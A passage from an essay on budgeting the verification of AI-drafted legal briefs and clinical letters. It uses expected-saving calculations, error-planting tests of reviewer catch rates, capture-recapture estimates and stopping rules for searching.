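| Check | *p* | *d* | *c* | Expected saving | *k* |
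|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a cited case | 2% | 95% | 3,000 | 57 | 1 |
| Compare a quotation with its source | 3% | 90% | 1,200 | 32 | 2 |
| Read the passage cited for a holding | 8% | 60% | 900 | 43 | 10 |
| Compare a fact with the record | 2% | 80% | 600 | 10 | 3 |
| Have a second lawyer reread the passage | 3% | 30% | 900 | 8 | 10 |

Every check is worthwhile except the last, the second lawyer's reading. It adds less because the first lawyer has already caught 60% of the misdescribed holdings, so only about 3% of the descriptions she approved are wrong. But if the whole case depended on one holding and a mistake about it would waste 9,000 minutes, the second reading would save an expected 81 minutes and would easily be worthwhile.

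For a brief with 30 citations, 10 quotations and 40 facts from the record, the first four checks take 470 minutes, or nearly eight hours. Reading the passages takes five of those hours. Looking up the cases takes only half an hour and is worthwhile even if the tool invents just one case in 2,000.

The 2% figure for invented cases is at least plausible. Liu and colleagues found rates from 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, though both models are now old. At 2%, a brief with thirty citations has a 45% chance of containing at least one invented case.

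The harm from a missed fault is much harder to estimate. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. The lawyer can instead calculate how much harm would justify the check, as Lijo (2026) does in *Counting the Bandages* for the decision to use an AI tool at all. Reading a passage is worthwhile if missing a misdescribed holding would be worse than losing 10 ÷ (0.08 × 0.60), or about 208 minutes, of work. She then only has to judge whether the harm would exceed that three and a half hours. She still has to make the checks her professional duties require, but the calculation can help her decide where to spend additional time.

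It can also help her decide when to stop searching for missing precedents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the draft omits a controlling case, each hour of searching has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists, and missing it would be as bad as losing 3,000 minutes. The first hour is worth 150 minutes. If she finds nothing, the chance that a case is missing falls to about 5%, and a second hour is worth 79 minutes. A third would be worth only about 41 minutes, less than the hour it takes, so she stops after two.

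In *Stopping rules for proofreading*, Ferguson and Hardwick (1989) analyzed a similar problem mathematically, with a penalty for each reading of a manuscript and for each misprint left in it. In one of their two models, the best policy is to fix the number of readings in advance, regardless of what the proofreader finds.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

A firm can estimate the catch rate by planting errors in its drafts. A colleague who isn't reviewing the drafts plants the errors and keeps a list. They should include deleted content as well as false statements, and each draft should contain only a few. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, put no more than four errors in each copy so that it would resemble a typical paper.

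Suppose a firm plants 20 errors across five briefs and the reviewer catches 14. Her catch rate is 14/20, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. If she also finds seven real errors, there were probably about 7 ÷ 0.70 = 10 in all, so about three are left. The ends of the interval give a total of 8 to 15 real errors, with one to eight left. This range doesn't account for chance in how many of the real errors she found.

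The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. Suppose ten of the planted errors were invented cases and the other ten were misdescribed holdings, and she caught all of the invented cases but only four of the misdescribed holdings. If the seven real errors she found were all misdescribed holdings, the relevant catch rate is 40%. The briefs then had 17 or 18 real errors of this kind, so ten or eleven are left rather than three.

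A firm should therefore calculate a separate rate for each kind of fault, but this requires many more planted errors. If a reviewer catches three out of four altered quotations, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 30% to 95%. Combining results over several months would help, as long as the tool and the reviewers stay about the same.

Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that calculations can be extremely misleading if they assume every misprint is equally easy to find. This assumption becomes more dangerous with repeated readings. In one example, each reading catches 90% of misprints on average, but some are harder to spot than others. After two readings, about twice as many misprints remain as the simple calculation predicts, and after three, about six times as many. Errors missed in one careful reading are mostly ones that another reading of the same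 kind will also miss.

A firm can also estimate the total number of errors in a brief without planting any. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) describes a method the mathematician George Pólya proposed in 1975. If one reader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, the total is about *ab*/*c*. For example, if one lawyer finds eight errors, another finds six, and four are the same, the brief has about 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12 errors. Together the lawyers have found ten, so about two are left. The lawyers must work separately, and the estimate will be too low if both find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

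The firm must remove every planted error before filing, because any left in could put a fabricated authority before a court. The safest method is to plant errors only in a copy and transfer the reviewer's corrections of real errors to the original. Someone other than the reviewer then checks the version for filing against the list of planted errors, confirming that it contains no planted text and includes any text that was deleted to create an error.

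### Measuring needless rewriting and discarded drafts

A reviewer could get a high catch rate by rewriting nearly everything, so a firm also needs to count how many verified passages she changes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* similarly included a copy of each paper without planted errors to count false alarms. Text that people wrote without AI also needs to be verified, since the agents that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs that predate language models.

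Suppose a reviewer changes 30 of 120 verified sentences. Another lawyer then compares the original and revised sentences without knowing which is which, and prefers the revision in 10 cases. The reviewer rewrote the other 20 sentences, about 17% of the 120, unnecessarily. The firm can measure the waste by recording the time spent on those changes. Some lawyers rewrite their junior colleagues' sentences just as often, so the firm would need to run a similar test on human drafts before blaming the changes on distrust of AI.

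Discarded drafts need a separate test because they are never reviewed sentence by sentence. A law firm could use the same blind comparison of used and discarded drafts that would suit a hospital. Without knowing which drafts were used, an experienced lawyer would count the errors in each one and estimate how long it would take to finish.

Both tests have to rely on professional judgment because lawyers can disagree about whether a sentence is better. Having a second lawyer assess some of the sample would at least give an idea of how much lawyers disagree.

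### When to check less, check more or write without AI

Lijo calculates how rare faults must be before checking stops being worthwhile. The threshold is the average time needed to find a fault divided by the difference between the time lost by missing it and the time needed to fix it. If finding a fault takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85% of drafts. To be 95% confident that a tool is below this rate, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no faults.

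A brief with thirty citations is unlikely to meet this standard. Even if only one citation in 1,000 were faulty, about 3% of such briefs would contain a faulty citation. But a lawyer can reasonably do fewer of the more time-consuming checks when the stakes are low or when she has good evidence that the tool is reliable. For an internal memo, for example, she might check every case but only a sample of the background facts.

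The reviewer should check more when a mistake would be especially harmful, when the field is unfamiliar, when the tool has just changed, or when she is using it for something it wasn't designed to do. If she finds one invented case, she should be more suspicious of the other citations, including those she passed after a quick look.

When she is unsure how reliable the tool is, she should err toward assuming it is less reliable. In Lijo's example, underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten leads to a loss of 33.5 minutes per draft, if errors are common enough. Overestimating it by the same factor leads to a loss of only about 7. Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI reviewer that checked briefs with nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the AI checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with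 none when given the true rate. The experiment did not test lawyers, who may not respond to a stated error rate in the same way.

She should write the brief without AI when prompting, checking and correcting would take longer than writing it herself. Suppose the checks above take eight hours, the search for missing cases two, and judging and correcting the argument two more, for a total of 12. AI saves time on a brief that would have taken 20 hours to research and write, but not on one that would have taken 10. It is less likely to save time on a brief about law she knows well, because she needs less research to write it. She may also prefer to write a brief herself if she will have to defend it in oral argument.

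It is often better to use AI for only part of the brief. Williams suggests splitting up a task and using the tool only for the parts where its reliability is known and its output is easy to verify. Slaw likewise argues that lawyers adopt AI for particular elements of their files, so its failure at legal research doesn't make it useless. A lawyer could have it draft the chronology from the exhibits while she researches and writes the legal argument. If she couldn't check the law even in a brief she wrote herself, writing without AI won't solve the problem, and she should get help from a colleague who knows the field or decline the task.

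### Adapting the procedure to a clinical letter

A physician reviewing an AI-drafted letter can follow the same order, though this adaptation is an inference. Before opening the draft, she reads the patient's record and notes the diagnosis, medication changes, pending results, symptoms that need urgent attention and who is responsible for the next step. She then checks the draft's names, medicines, doses, allergies, dates and test values against the record. Next, she compares each clinical statement with the note or report that supports it. Finally, she judges whether the advice suits this patient and whether the patient will understand it.

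*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), a study of AI-drafted documents for drug regulators, gives some idea of what she might find. Expert reviewers found wrong values, such as a draft saying an effect began after 11 hours when it began after 7, and claims that an effect depended on the dose when it didn't. The drafts also left out group sizes and dosing schedules. They were technical reports, but letters to patients could contain similar faults.

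A reply to a portal message may deserve only a minute or two, too little time for a written list. The physician can still read the patient's message before the draft and decide what the reply must say, such as that a child with signs of ketoacidosis needs emergency care. If the answer fits in two sentences, typing it will probably be quicker than reviewing a draft. She should check every dose, because that takes seconds and a wrong dose can injure the patient. A hospital that plants errors to measure how many its physicians catch should do so only in a test inbox that cannot send messages to patients.
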